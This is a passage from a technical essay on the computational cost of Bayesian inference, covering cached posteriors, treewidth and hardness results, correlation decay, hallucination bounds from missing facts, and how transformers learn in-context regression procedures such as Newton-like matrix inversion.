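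In *Workload-Aware Materialization of Junction Trees*, Ciaperoni, Aslay and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to junction trees, another exact method, which already stores a table for each of many small groups of related variables. Storing additional tables chosen for the expected queries reduced the remaining work by 20–40% on average when there was enough storage.

These methods always return the exact posterior. If the mix of queries changes, the stored tables may become useless, but Aslay and colleagues point out that queries then take no longer than they would without the tables. A neural network trained on the wrong mix of queries loses accuracy instead.

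People also seem to store parts of answers. In the experiment with military officers described earlier, answering a simple question first affected answers to a harder one that contained it. Gershman and Goodman ran a second experiment with 134 participants, who had to decide quickly whether an officer would defect. Participants answered the harder question faster than a similar question with no reusable part, but only if the simple one had come first.

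When people reuse an earlier answer, they can carry its errors into the next one. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) told 84 people that a photo contained, say, a table, and asked how likely it was also to contain an object beginning with C. Some versions of the question named typical examples, such as a chair, and others named odd ones, such as a cow or a canoe. Typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered them, though the examples should make no difference, since all of them begin with C.

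Participants then answered a question about objects beginning with C or R, with no examples. Those who had seen the odd examples again gave lower estimates. The effect of typical examples did not carry over in this experiment, but it did in a second one with 80 people. In that second experiment, the correlation between the two answers was 0.41 when the follow-up question contained the first question, and 0.15 when the two questions shared no letter.

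Participants in that experiment also had to remember a string of digits, some of them while answering the second question. Those participants remembered the digits better when they could reuse their first answer, which suggests that reuse saved them effort. Dasgupta and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that people store the final estimate and discard the examples they had thought of.

### When is a near-repeat near enough?

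Measurements rarely repeat exactly, but a cache can still return the answer for the nearest stored measurement if the posterior changes little between the two. For a simple class of problems, we can calculate how much the posterior can change.

Suppose a hidden quantity θ produces a reading x = f(θ) + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and f(θ) always lies within a range of width R. Bayes's rule then implies that moving the reading from x to x′ changes the odds between any two values of θ by a factor of at most exp(R·|x − x′|/σ²). It follows that

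total variation distance ≤ tanh( R·|x − x′| / 4σ² )

For small changes the right-hand side is roughly R·|x − x′|/4σ². Halving the noise therefore makes the bound four times worse.

For example, before any reading, a machine part is equally likely to be sound, in which case a sensor should read 0, or faulty, in which case it should read 1. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, readings of 0.45 and 0.55 give fault probabilities of 45% and 55%, so using one answer for the other causes an error of 10 percentage points. With a better sensor, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same readings give 0.7% and 99.3%, and the error is about 99 percentage points.

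But the precise sensor is a problem only near the midpoint. Below 0.3 the probability of a fault is practically zero and above 0.7 it is practically one, so one stored answer is enough for each region. The bound applies to the worst region, near the midpoint, but a cache can store more answers there and fewer elsewhere.

The number of measurements is a more serious obstacle. If each one ranges from 0 to 1 and the cache needs stored points 0.1 apart, three measurements require 10³ = 1,000 stored points, and 20 require 10²⁰. A computer that worked out a billion answers per second would need about 3,000 years to fill that cache. Real data often vary in far fewer directions than there are measurements, and then the cache needs to cover only the combinations that occur.

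How similar two written questions are may have little to do with how similar their answers are. The answer to "Is July a winter month in Australia?" is yes, but changing "Australia" to "Austria" makes it no. Adding "not" to a statement with a probability of 99% produces one with a probability of 1%. A similarity measure based on topic and wording will tend to rate such pairs as similar.

Near-repeats also make it harder to decide what to store. If only exact repeats count, the best fixed cache holds the most common questions, but if each stored answer also serves similar questions, filling the cache with popular but nearly identical ones wastes space. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, proved that finding the best way to manage such a cache is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of future queries, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases. For a fixed cache,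 repeatedly adding the entry that covers the most queries not yet covered again achieves at least 63% of the best possible number of hits.

A cache can instead store a procedure for answering a whole family of questions. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested this on 10,000 artificial shopping requests that shared a structure but asked for different items. An exact-match cache had no hits, and every hit from GPTCache was wrong because it returned the answer for another item. The proposed method writes a small program that picks out the relevant details and constructs the answer. When only the details changed, the method handled over 97% of requests with about 2% wrong hits. When the verbs varied too, it handled 84% and made more mistakes. The program is a simple version of the learned function that replaced the clinic's table, and it also works only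 where the cases follow a common rule.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no useful rule. Knowing a million people's birthdays does not help predict a stranger's, so a network can only memorize these facts one by one. The missing mass then limits how often a system can be right if it always gives a definite answer.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday mentions in a training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern people whose birthday never appears in the text. If questions about birthdays follow the same distribution, even a model that remembers the text perfectly will, if it always names a date, be wrong in 364 out of 365 of those cases, for an overall error rate of about 20%.

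In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved a more general result about *calibrated* models, whose assigned probabilities match the actual frequencies. As *Innovation* (2026) restates it, such a model must produce false statements at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass of facts, under certain assumptions about how facts are distributed. The possible error in this estimate grows with the size of the training text unless one makes a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

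*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to errors in general by comparing producing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. The rate of false output is at least twice the error rate on the judging task, minus terms that depend partly on calibration. The bound holds for any network design, even when the training text contains no errors.

The bound is less useful for predicting a particular model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined whether the bound could serve as an exact formula and found that the coefficients varied widely with model type, model size and data.

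These results apply to systems that produce definite statements. A system that returns probabilities can give the correct posterior for a fact it has never seen. If it has no information about a stranger's birthday, for example, the correct posterior for any given date is about 1/365. To output this number for strangers only, a network has to distinguish between people whose birthdays it has learned and people whose birthdays it hasn't.

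## When does local structure keep inference cheap?

Many new queries combine familiar relationships, although some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no rule. In the imaginary clinic with 30 symptoms, for example, each symptom depends only on influenza, so 61 numbers describe the whole model: the share of visitors with influenza and, for each symptom, how common it is with and without the illness.

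A *graphical model* is a diagram of such structure. It has a node for each variable and a link between variables that depend on each other directly. The probability of any complete set of values is a product of entries from small tables, one table for each link or small group of linked variables. The Bayesian networks in earlier sections are graphical models whose links are arrows. How much computation a posterior takes depends on the pattern and strength of the links.

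### Removing variables one at a time

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that every day is either wet or dry and has a 75% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Monday was wet, and we want the probability that Thursday will be wet. The direct method is to list every combination of weather on Tuesday and Wednesday and add up the probabilities. There are only four combinations here, but there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if 1,000 days lay in between.

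*Variable elimination*, the method whose intermediate tables Aslay and colleagues stored for expected queries, sums over one day at a time:

1. Tuesday is wet with probability 0.75.
2. Wednesday can be wet after a wet Tuesday or a dry one, so its probability is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Tuesday now plays no further part.
3. In the same way, Thursday's probability is 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.5625.

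Each extra day adds the same small amount of work, and later evidence is easy to include. If Thursday turns out wet, the posterior probability that Wednesday was wet is 0.625 × 0.75 / 0.5625, or 83%.

Removing a variable creates a table that covers all of its remaining neighbours. A variable on a chain never has more than two neighbours, but in other graphs the order of removal can greatly affect table size. If the clinic's algorithm removes influenza first, it creates a table over all 30 symptoms, with a billion entries, whereas removing the symptoms first keeps every table to at most two variables.

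### Treewidth

*Treewidth* measures how large the tables get under the best possible order. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) gives the standard definition. It uses overlapping groups of variables, called bags, that cover the graph and are arranged in a tree. Every linked pair must share a bag, and the bags containing any one variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth w is the smallest width of any such arrangement. The four days fit into the bags {Monday, Tuesday}, {Tuesday, Wednesday} and {Wednesday, Thursday}, so their treewidth is 1. A closed loop of variables has treewidth 2.

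With yes-or-no variables, a bag of w + 1 variables needs a table of 2^(w+1) entries, and n variables need at most n bags. The total is therefore about

n · 2^(w+1)

For 1,000 variables and a treewidth of 2, this comes to 8,000 entries. For a treewidth of 40, it comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, which would take a computer 25 days to process at a billion entries per second.

Inference isn't guaranteed to be fast when each variable has few links, because the treewidth can still be large. A 40-by-40 grid has a treewidth of 40, even though each variable links only to its nearest neighbours. Randomly placed links are worse. According to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012), the treewidth of a random graph almost surely grows in proportion to the number of variables once the ratio of links to variables exceeds a certain threshold.

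*A Sufficiently Fast Algorithm for Finding Close to Optimal Junction Trees* (2013) points out that inference takes only polynomial computation if treewidth grows with the logarithm of n. At w = log₂ n, the formula above gives 2n², or 2 million entries for 1,000 variables. Some real data seem to fit models with limited treewidth. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that limiting treewidth does not greatly restrict how well a model can describe real datasets, and that it may even improve predictions on new data.

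### Does cheap inference require low treewidth?

Low treewidth is enough to make exact inference fast. Two results suggest that it is also necessary if we consider only the pattern of links, though both rely on unproved assumptions that most computer scientists accept.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) show in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no inference algorithm that accepts every Bayesian network can run in polynomial time when the treewidth is unbounded, if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis also implies that the exponent in the inference algorithm's running time must grow at least about as fast as w / log w, where w is the treewidth, so existing exact methods are close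 to the best possible. They measure treewidth after linking any two variables that have arrows to the same third variable, so a variable with 20 parents forces a treewidth of at least 20.

The proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values that obey rules about pairs of variables, as in drawing up a timetable. It converts any such problem into a Bayesian network in which one event has a probability above zero exactly when a solution exists, and the conversion raises the treewidth by at most three. The proof works only if variables can take arbitrarily many values, and it leaves open whether an algorithm could exploit some special pattern of links.

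Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha had already dealt with yes-or-no variables in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2008). They proved that even on the easiest graph for each treewidth, the running time with the worst-case link strengths grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth.

Inference is hard on graphs of high treewidth when an opponent chooses the link strengths, because every such graph can be turned into a large grid by deleting nodes and links and merging neighbours. The opponent can reproduce these operations through the choice of link strengths. A table of equal entries effectively deletes a link, and a table that forces two variables to be equal merges them. A large enough grid can be reduced in the same way to any graph that can be drawn on a flat page without crossing links, and inference on those graphs is hard in general.

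When Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote, this argument relied on a conjecture that the treewidth required to force a g-by-g grid grows only polynomially with g. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved it in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*. Their version required a treewidth of about g⁹⁸, which Chuzhoy and Tan later reduced to g⁹. Hajiaghayi (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem*, reduced it to about g⁶. With this bound, the formula of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which also assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that the running time must grow at least like 2 to the power w^(1/12), ignoring logarithmic factors. The known algorithms take about 2^w, which is far above this lower bound.

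The theorem's other assumption, a stronger form of P ≠ NP, rules out efficient solutions even with unlimited preparation for each problem size. The proof therefore also applies to amortized inference, even when a separate algorithm is prepared in advance for every graph. A neural network of reasonable size trained on one graph of high treewidth will fail on some choice of link strengths, however long it is trained. The theorem doesn't directly cover a network trained on a single model with fixed link strengths, where only the evidence changes from query to query.

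These hardness results describe worst cases, and their proofs mainly concern exact inference. Approximate inference is also NP-hard in general, but many models have link strengths that make good approximations easy to compute.

### Few steps in total or few steps in a row

A sequential algorithm handles a chain of 1,000 days easily, but it takes about 1,000 steps, each using the result of the one before. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, perhaps a few dozen. Each layer can do many calculations at once but needs the previous layer's output. A query can therefore require little total computation and still need more consecutive steps than the network can perform in one pass.

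For the weather, we can avoid this by combining the tables for neighbouring links in pairs, all at the same time. Each resulting table leads from one day to two days later. We then combine these tables in pairs, and so on. A chain of 1,000 links takes ten rounds instead of 1,000, though it requires somewhat more arithmetic in total.

Elberfeld, Jakoby and Tantau (2011), in *Algorithmic Meta Theorems for Circuit Classes of Constant and Logarithmic Depth*, extended this idea beyond chains to a broad class of yes-or-no and counting problems on graphs. They studied the depth of circuits that solve these problems, meaning the number of simple gates in a row between input and output. Inference is a weighted form of counting, and it fits their framework when the link strengths come from a fixed list. If the treewidth has a fixed limit and the input includes the arrangement of bags, the depth grows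 only with the logarithm of the graph's size. Processing a long, thin arrangement of bags directly would take many steps in a row, so their method first rebalances it into a shallow tree.

Constant depth is possible for graphs of any size under a stricter condition, a limit on *tree-depth*. A graph's tree-depth is the smallest number of levels needed to arrange its variables in a hierarchy where every link joins a variable to one of its ancestors or descendants. A graph of tree-depth d has no path of more than 2ᵈ − 2 links, so low tree-depth rules out long paths.

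| Model | Variables | Treewidth | Tree-depth | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with 30 symptoms | 31 | 1 | 2 | 124 |
| Chain of days | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 40-by-40 grid | 1,600 | 40 | at least 41 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The clinic's tree-depth stays at 2 however many symptoms the nurse adds, so a network of fixed depth can handle all of them. The chain's tree-depth rises by one each time its length doubles.

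Some chains still allow solutions of constant depth. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) identifies which ones do among *automata*, which are chains without randomness. An automaton takes a sequence of inputs, and its previous state and current input fully determine its next state. The simplest example tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer (the design behind most language models) can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd, instead of switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1.

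Liu and colleagues call any such solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that every automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth, which combines the inputs in pairs like the weather tables. A large class, called solvable automata, has shortcuts whose depth does not depend on the length. One automaton outside this class tracks the order of five cards through a series of swaps. A person can do this with one simple step per swap, but no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do it for every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different, are equal.

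In practice, transformers often learn shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the one for five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. However, training was unstable, and the more complex automata needed more layers.

The shortcuts worked less well on other kinds of sequence. In the odd-or-even task, half of the training inputs were 1s on average, so a sequence of 100 nearly always contained between 35 and 65 of them. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half. The errors depended on the count, as one would expect if the network had learned whether a total is odd or even only for the totals in its training data. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which processes one input at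 a time, remained perfectly accurate in these tests, as did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to output each intermediate state.

### When distant evidence fades

In the weather example, a wet Monday raised the probability of rain 25 percentage points above 50% on Tuesday, 12.5 on Wednesday and 6.25 on Thursday, with the effect halving at each link. Ten days after a wet Monday, the probability of rain is 50.05%, compared with 49.95% after a dry one, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points. This fading of influence with distance is called *correlation decay*.

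Local structure allows an algorithm to ignore most of the chain. Suppose we never observe the weather itself and have only an unreliable report for each day. We could estimate one day's weather from the reports for that day and the ten days on either side. Leaving out all the other reports changes the posterior by less than 0.001, whatever they contain and however long the chain is. This estimate is a function of 21 reports, and the same function works for every day away from the ends of the chain. A network of fixed depth can learn such a function, even if an exact answer would require a depth that grows with the chain.

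Correlation decay can also help when treewidth is high. If an accurate answer on the 40-by-40 grid needs only the variables within ten links of the query, that neighbourhood contains at most 221 variables and has a treewidth of at most 21. Exact inference on it requires fewer than a billion table entries, compared with 3.5 × 10¹⁵ for the whole grid.

When a graph branches, the influence along each path has to fade fast enough to make up for the growing number of paths. The *hard-core model* from statistical physics shows what happens when it doesn't. Each node is either occupied or empty, and two linked nodes can't both be occupied. Every permitted arrangement has a probability proportional to λ^k, where k is the number of occupied nodes, so a larger λ favours fuller arrangements. On an endless tree in which every node has d neighbours, distant nodes lose their influence only if λ is at most

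λ_c = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d

For d = 6 this is 3125/4096, or about 0.76.

At λ = 0.5, the effect of the outermost nodes on the central one eventually shrinks by about 16% with each further link. At λ = 1, part of the effect never disappears. The central node is occupied with probability about 41% if the nodes at some large, even distance are all occupied, and about 4% if they are all empty.

Exact inference on a tree is easy in either case, because a tree has treewidth 1. But on graphs with loops, the same threshold separates easy approximation from hard. Dror Weitz proved in 2006 that for any λ below the threshold, an efficient algorithm can approximate the total weight of all arrangements as closely as desired, on every graph whose nodes have at most d neighbours. The probabilities for single nodes follow from such totals. Allan Sly proved in 2010 that just above the threshold no efficient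 algorithm can do this for all such graphs, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. He proved the same for λ = 1 and d = 6, whereas Weitz's algorithm works for λ = 1 and d = 5, because the threshold there is about 1.05.

Even on the easy side, inference can require an enormous neighbourhood. At λ = 0.5 and d = 6, the outermost nodes must be more than 30 links away before their effect falls below 0.001, and a tree has over 10²¹ nodes within that distance. Correlation decay makes one-pass answers practical when influence fades within a few links or when the graph branches little.

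### Which models allow one shared function?

Margossian and Blei (2023) asked in *Amortized Variational Inference* when a single function can replace fitting a separate answer for each hidden variable. Their models have a hidden variable zₙ for each observation xₙ and unknown quantities θ that all observations share. The benchmark is the best approximation that treats the hidden variables as independent and fits each one separately. If the single function matches this benchmark, the amortization gap is zero, though an approximation gap may remain between the benchmark and the true posterior.

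They proved that a function of xₙ alone can always close the gap in *simple hierarchical models*, where each observation depends only on its own hidden variable and on θ. No other pattern of links in the class they studied guarantees this. In one of their examples, xₙ equals θ + τzₙ plus noise with standard deviation σ, each zₙ has a standard bell curve as its prior, and all values of θ are equally plausible beforehand. The best estimate of zₙ is then

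τ / (σ² + τ²) · (xₙ − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of all the observations. The other observations do matter, but only through x̄, which is the same for every n. The shared function needs just a slope, an intercept and one common variance, whether there are ten observations or 10,000. In a test with 10,000, learning these three numbers gave the same result as fitting every variable separately and took about a tenth of the time.

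The function applies to only one dataset, because a new dataset has a different x̄ and therefore a different intercept. A network used for many datasets would need x̄ as an extra input.

In other models, the network needs more than one observation to infer each hidden variable. In what Margossian and Blei call a saw time series, each hidden variable also depends on the previous observation, so the same xₙ can have different correct answers depending on xₙ₋₁. A small network that received both xₙ₋₁ and xₙ closed the gap with four units in each of its two hidden layers. A network that received only xₙ did not close it even with 20 units per layer, because it lacked the information in xₙ₋₁.

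In a hidden Markov model, each hidden variable depends on the previous one. Every observation affects every hidden variable, and by a different amount for each, so in general a function that sees only part of the data cannot close the gap exactly, even with a wider window. In the weather example with unreliable reports, which is a hidden Markov model, a window of 21 reports never gives the exact posterior but comes within 0.001 of it. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect shared function, but a very good one is still possible wherever influence fades quickly. Where it fades slowly, Margossian and Blei's results support refining the shared function's answer for each case.

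### What a network learns from local samples

So far the structure of the model was known, but a language model has to learn it from examples, and a text usually covers only a few closely related things. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, examined what a neural network can learn from such partial views. They generated Bayesian networks with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links, and for each one they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. Most samples showed only one neighbourhood, meaning a central variable and those within a few links of it, with some missing at random. In each network, they also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never included both members of a pair in the same sample.

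The researchers then used the transformer to estimate the probability of one variable given another. For strongly related pairs that had appeared together, the direct answers were good, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004, or a typical error of about 6 percentage points. A control experiment kept the small samples but grouped the variables according to an unrelated network, so related variables seldom appeared together. For pairs the researchers had not kept apart, the typical error rose to about 23 points. Because the samples were small in both cases, the difference came from how often related variables shared a sample.

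For the pairs that never appeared together, the transformer's direct answers were clearly worse than those it gave after generating values for intermediate variables, which the researchers averaged over ten runs. This second method is close to variable elimination, with random samples in place of exact sums. It worked nearly as well when the transformer chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

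Prystawski and colleagues proved a simple version of this result for a chain. If a learner sees only neighbouring pairs, and training also pulls its answers slightly towards uniform probabilities, its best direct answer for two distant variables is uniform, because it never sees them together. Going link by link produces a mixture of the true answer and the uniform one, which is always closer to the truth. The transformers' direct answers instead tended towards the target's overall frequency, ignoring the evidence. This tendency was strongest with the wrongly grouped samples, while with properly local samples the answers moved only part of the way towards that frequency.

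Answering step by step also required less training. A transformer trained on local samples matched the true probabilities very closely this way after about 120 million tokens (units of text). A transformer trained on samples of all 100 variables, with no pairs held apart, needed more than three times as much training to match them equally well in a single step.

These experiments made distant queries harder than usual. Prystawski and colleagues deliberately favoured strong links, and from 100 generated networks they kept the ten whose separated pairs of variables had the strongest relationships. They explain that most distant variables would otherwise have influenced each other so little that a transformer could have come close to the right answer without learning the relationship. One-pass answers are therefore most at risk of error for variables that rarely appear together in training but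 still strongly affect each other.

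## When can the posterior be computed from a few summary numbers?

Some queries concern a single unknown but come with a lot of evidence, such as hundreds of patient records about one drug's success rate. They can still need little computation if a few totals contain all the information in the evidence about that unknown.

### Counting successes

Suppose 20 patients take a drug with an unknown success rate θ, and 7 recover. The probability of their outcomes is θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³ regardless of order, so two sets of records with the same counts lead to the same posterior. Statisticians call a summary a *sufficient statistic* if you can discard the rest of the data without changing the posterior.

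A convenient prior for a success rate is the *Beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). If the prior is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.20, Bayes's rule multiplies it by the probability of the data:

θ(1 − θ)⁷ × θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³ = θ⁸(1 − θ)²⁰

This is the shape of Beta(9, 21), which has mean 9/30 = 0.30. A model is *conjugate* if the posterior has the same form as the prior, so that updating only changes a few parameters. Here we add the successes to a and the failures to b.

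The mean is also the probability that the next patient will recover. A network only has to count, add and divide once to output it. Other queries take more work, such as the probability that the success rate exceeds 50%, which is 1.2% here. But this probability also depends only on the two parameters, so a network can learn one function of two numbers and use it for every dataset.

One network design that closely matches this structure applies the same small network to every record, adds up the results and passes the total to a second network. Shreshtth and colleagues point out that sufficient statistics are sums of this kind in *exponential families*, which include the binomial, Gaussian and Poisson distributions. Taking an average instead of a sum would lose the number of records. Seven recoveries among 20 patients and 70 among 200 have the same average, but the first gives a posterior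 mean of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the second gives 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

*Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026) discusses networks that turn random numbers into draws from a posterior. In the conjugate Gaussian case, the ideal learned function equals the exact formula, so using one function for all datasets loses no accuracy in principle. For many other models, no fixed-size summary is enough to compute the posterior. For example, if measurement errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, every reading carries information that a short list of totals would lose.

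### A formula with a matrix inverse

Conjugate models can still be hard to compute. In linear regression, each output y is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise, and the task is to infer the weights. Let the rows of a matrix X hold the inputs of n observations and let the vector y hold the outputs. If the noise has a known variance σ² and each weight has a standard bell curve as its prior, the posterior is Gaussian with

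mean = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance = σ² (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹

The posterior depends on the data only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which are sums over observations. With 20 inputs, they contain 230 distinct numbers, however many observations there are. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) notes that the posterior mean equals the ridge regression estimate with penalty σ².

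The inverse is the difficult part. Suppose two inputs are nearly identical, so that XᵀX, after rescaling, has 1 on the diagonal and 0.98 elsewhere. Without the noise term, an error of 0.01 in one entry of Xᵀy then raises one weight by about 0.25 and lowers the other by about as much. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but their difference poorly.

The *condition number* κ measures this problem. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix divided by the smallest, where the eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In the example they are 1.98 and 0.02, so κ is 99. The term σ²I adds σ² to every eigenvalue, which lowers κ, so noisier data make the inversion easier.

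A network can approximate the inverse by repeating a simple step. *Gradient descent* starts from a guess for the weights and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Newton's method* improves an estimate M of the inverse of a matrix S by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM

Newton's method can estimate the inverse of 4, which is 0.25, from a first guess of 0.1. The guess becomes 0.16, then 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The method uses only multiplication and subtraction. Each step squares the relative error, so k Newton steps reduce the error as much as 2ᵏ gradient descent steps from the same starting point. The table shows how many steps each method needs to cut the error to a millionth, with the best fixed step size for gradient descent.

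| Condition number | Gradient steps | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 7 |
| 100 | 691 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6,908 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 69,078 | 17 |

The number of gradient steps grows in proportion to κ, and the number of Newton steps in proportion to log κ. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) points out that a transformer performing gradient descent layer by layer therefore needs a depth proportional to κ. A fixed forward pass of a few dozen layers could use gradient descent only for regressions with small κ, but it has room for 17 Newton steps.

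### What transformers learn to do with regressions

Researchers have studied this question with *in-context learning*, in which a trained network receives a list of example inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input without changing its weights. Each list comes from a different regression problem, so the network has to learn a general procedure.

In 2022 Shivam Garg and three colleagues trained transformers this way, and on linear functions the transformers predicted about as well as least squares, the standard exact method, according to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026). Johannes von Oswald and others then proposed that each layer performs one step of gradient descent, and showed that there are weights that make a layer do this.

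Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested that proposal on a 12-layer transformer and regressions with 20 inputs, up to 40 examples and mostly no noise. They retrained the output stage on each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. They then looked for the number of gradient descent or Newton steps that gave errors most similar to that layer's. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton steps. Matching successive layers with gradient descent took exponentially more steps.

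Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer on inputs with a condition number of 100, oriented differently in every list so that it could not memorize a correction. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on these inputs. The transformer still did as well as 21 steps of Newton's method, the same number as on easy inputs. Fu and colleagues don't conclude that transformers run Newton's method, because other fast methods match the layers about equally well.

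In a later study, *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained simplified transformers to fill in a hidden block of a matrix, with condition numbers of around 1,000. They removed small weights and rounded the others until a two-line formula remained, which closely reproduced the values inside the network at every layer. The formula shrinks the matrix most in the directions where it is largest, so the problem becomes better conditioned from layer to layer. They proved that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the condition number κ. The same formula emerged when they limited the network's width or split the data among several parts of the network.

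With noisy data, the exact posterior gives the best possible prediction. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* reports that on regressions with 25 inputs, the share of variation explained by an ordinary transformer was within about 1% of that optimum. The paper's own brain-inspired network, which updates its estimate one example at a time, fell 17–18% short.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, asked whether a network can also get the width of the posterior right. They studied *Gaussian process regression*, which fits a smooth curve to n noisy points. Each prediction is a bell curve whose mean and variance both involve the inverse of an n-by-n matrix. They constructed weights so that each layer performs one step of an iterative method for computing both, and a small final network turns the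 results into probabilities for a row of bins. In trained networks, the total variation distance from the true posterior shrank as the depth increased from 2 to 32 layers and as the bins became finer.

The number of data points, n, also mattered. Kang and colleagues trained on 64 to 128 points and tested on 40 to 200. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix grows with n, so a step size that suits 128 points can be too large for 200 and make the solution diverge. Errors rose sharply outside the training range when the network's attention weights, which set how much each data point contributes, could have any total. They stayed stable when the network divided these weights by their sum, as standard transformers do. Even then, the error at a given depth increased with n, and in their simplified construction the sufficient depth grows in proportion to n. They proved that suitable network weights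 exist but did not prove that training will find them.

The learned procedures are less reliable than the algorithms they resemble. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of standard transformers stopped improving at around 10⁻⁸, with almost no difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. They traced the limit to the softmax function in standard attention, which cannot multiply two numbers exactly. A squared error of 10⁻⁸ means a typical error of 0.0001, which hardly matters for a probability. The transformer's sensitivity to scale is more worrying. Making the regression's weights and outputs ten times larger left the problem essentially unchanged but raised the squared error by a factor of 10⁸, because the network had learned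 a procedure that worked only at the scale of its training data.

### Why large datasets tend to give bell curves

Most models are not conjugate, but with enough data many posteriors come close to a Gaussian, which d numbers for its centre and d(d + 1)/2 for its covariance describe completely. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* says when this happens. Let θ̂ₙ be the value that makes n observations most probable, and let θ\* be the true value. The *Fisher information* I(θ\*) is a matrix that measures how much one observation reveals about θ on average. Then the posterior πₙ satisfies

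TV( πₙ , N( θ̂ₙ , (n · I(θ\*))⁻¹ ) ) → 0 as n → ∞

where TV is the total variation distance and N(m, C) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. The convergence holds with a probability that approaches 1 over random datasets. In words, the posterior becomes a bell curve around the best-fitting value, its width shrinks like 1/√n, and the prior stops mattering.

The classical version requires that the observations are independent and come from the model, and that the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows. The true value of θ must lie inside the permitted range, not on its edge, and the prior density must be positive near that value. The probability of the data must change smoothly with θ. Different values of θ must produce distinguishable data, and the Fisher information matrix must have an inverse.

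The theorem's Gaussian depends on the unknown true value, so nobody can compute it in practice. The *Laplace approximation* instead centers a Gaussian at the posterior's peak and sets its covariance to the inverse of the curvature there (the matrix of second derivatives of minus the log posterior). For Beta(9, 21), the peak is at 8/28 = 0.286 and the curvature is 137.2, so the standard deviation is 1/√137.2 = 0.085.

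| | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.300 | 0.286 |
| Central 95% interval | 0.15 to 0.47 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Success rate above 30% | 47.9% | 43.4% |
| Success rate above 50% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Success rate below 10% | 0.16% | 1.5% |

The total variation distance is 0.05, so no probability is wrong by more than about 5 percentage points. But the true posterior has a longer tail towards high success rates, which a symmetrical curve cannot reproduce, so the approximation halves one small probability and makes another nine times too large.

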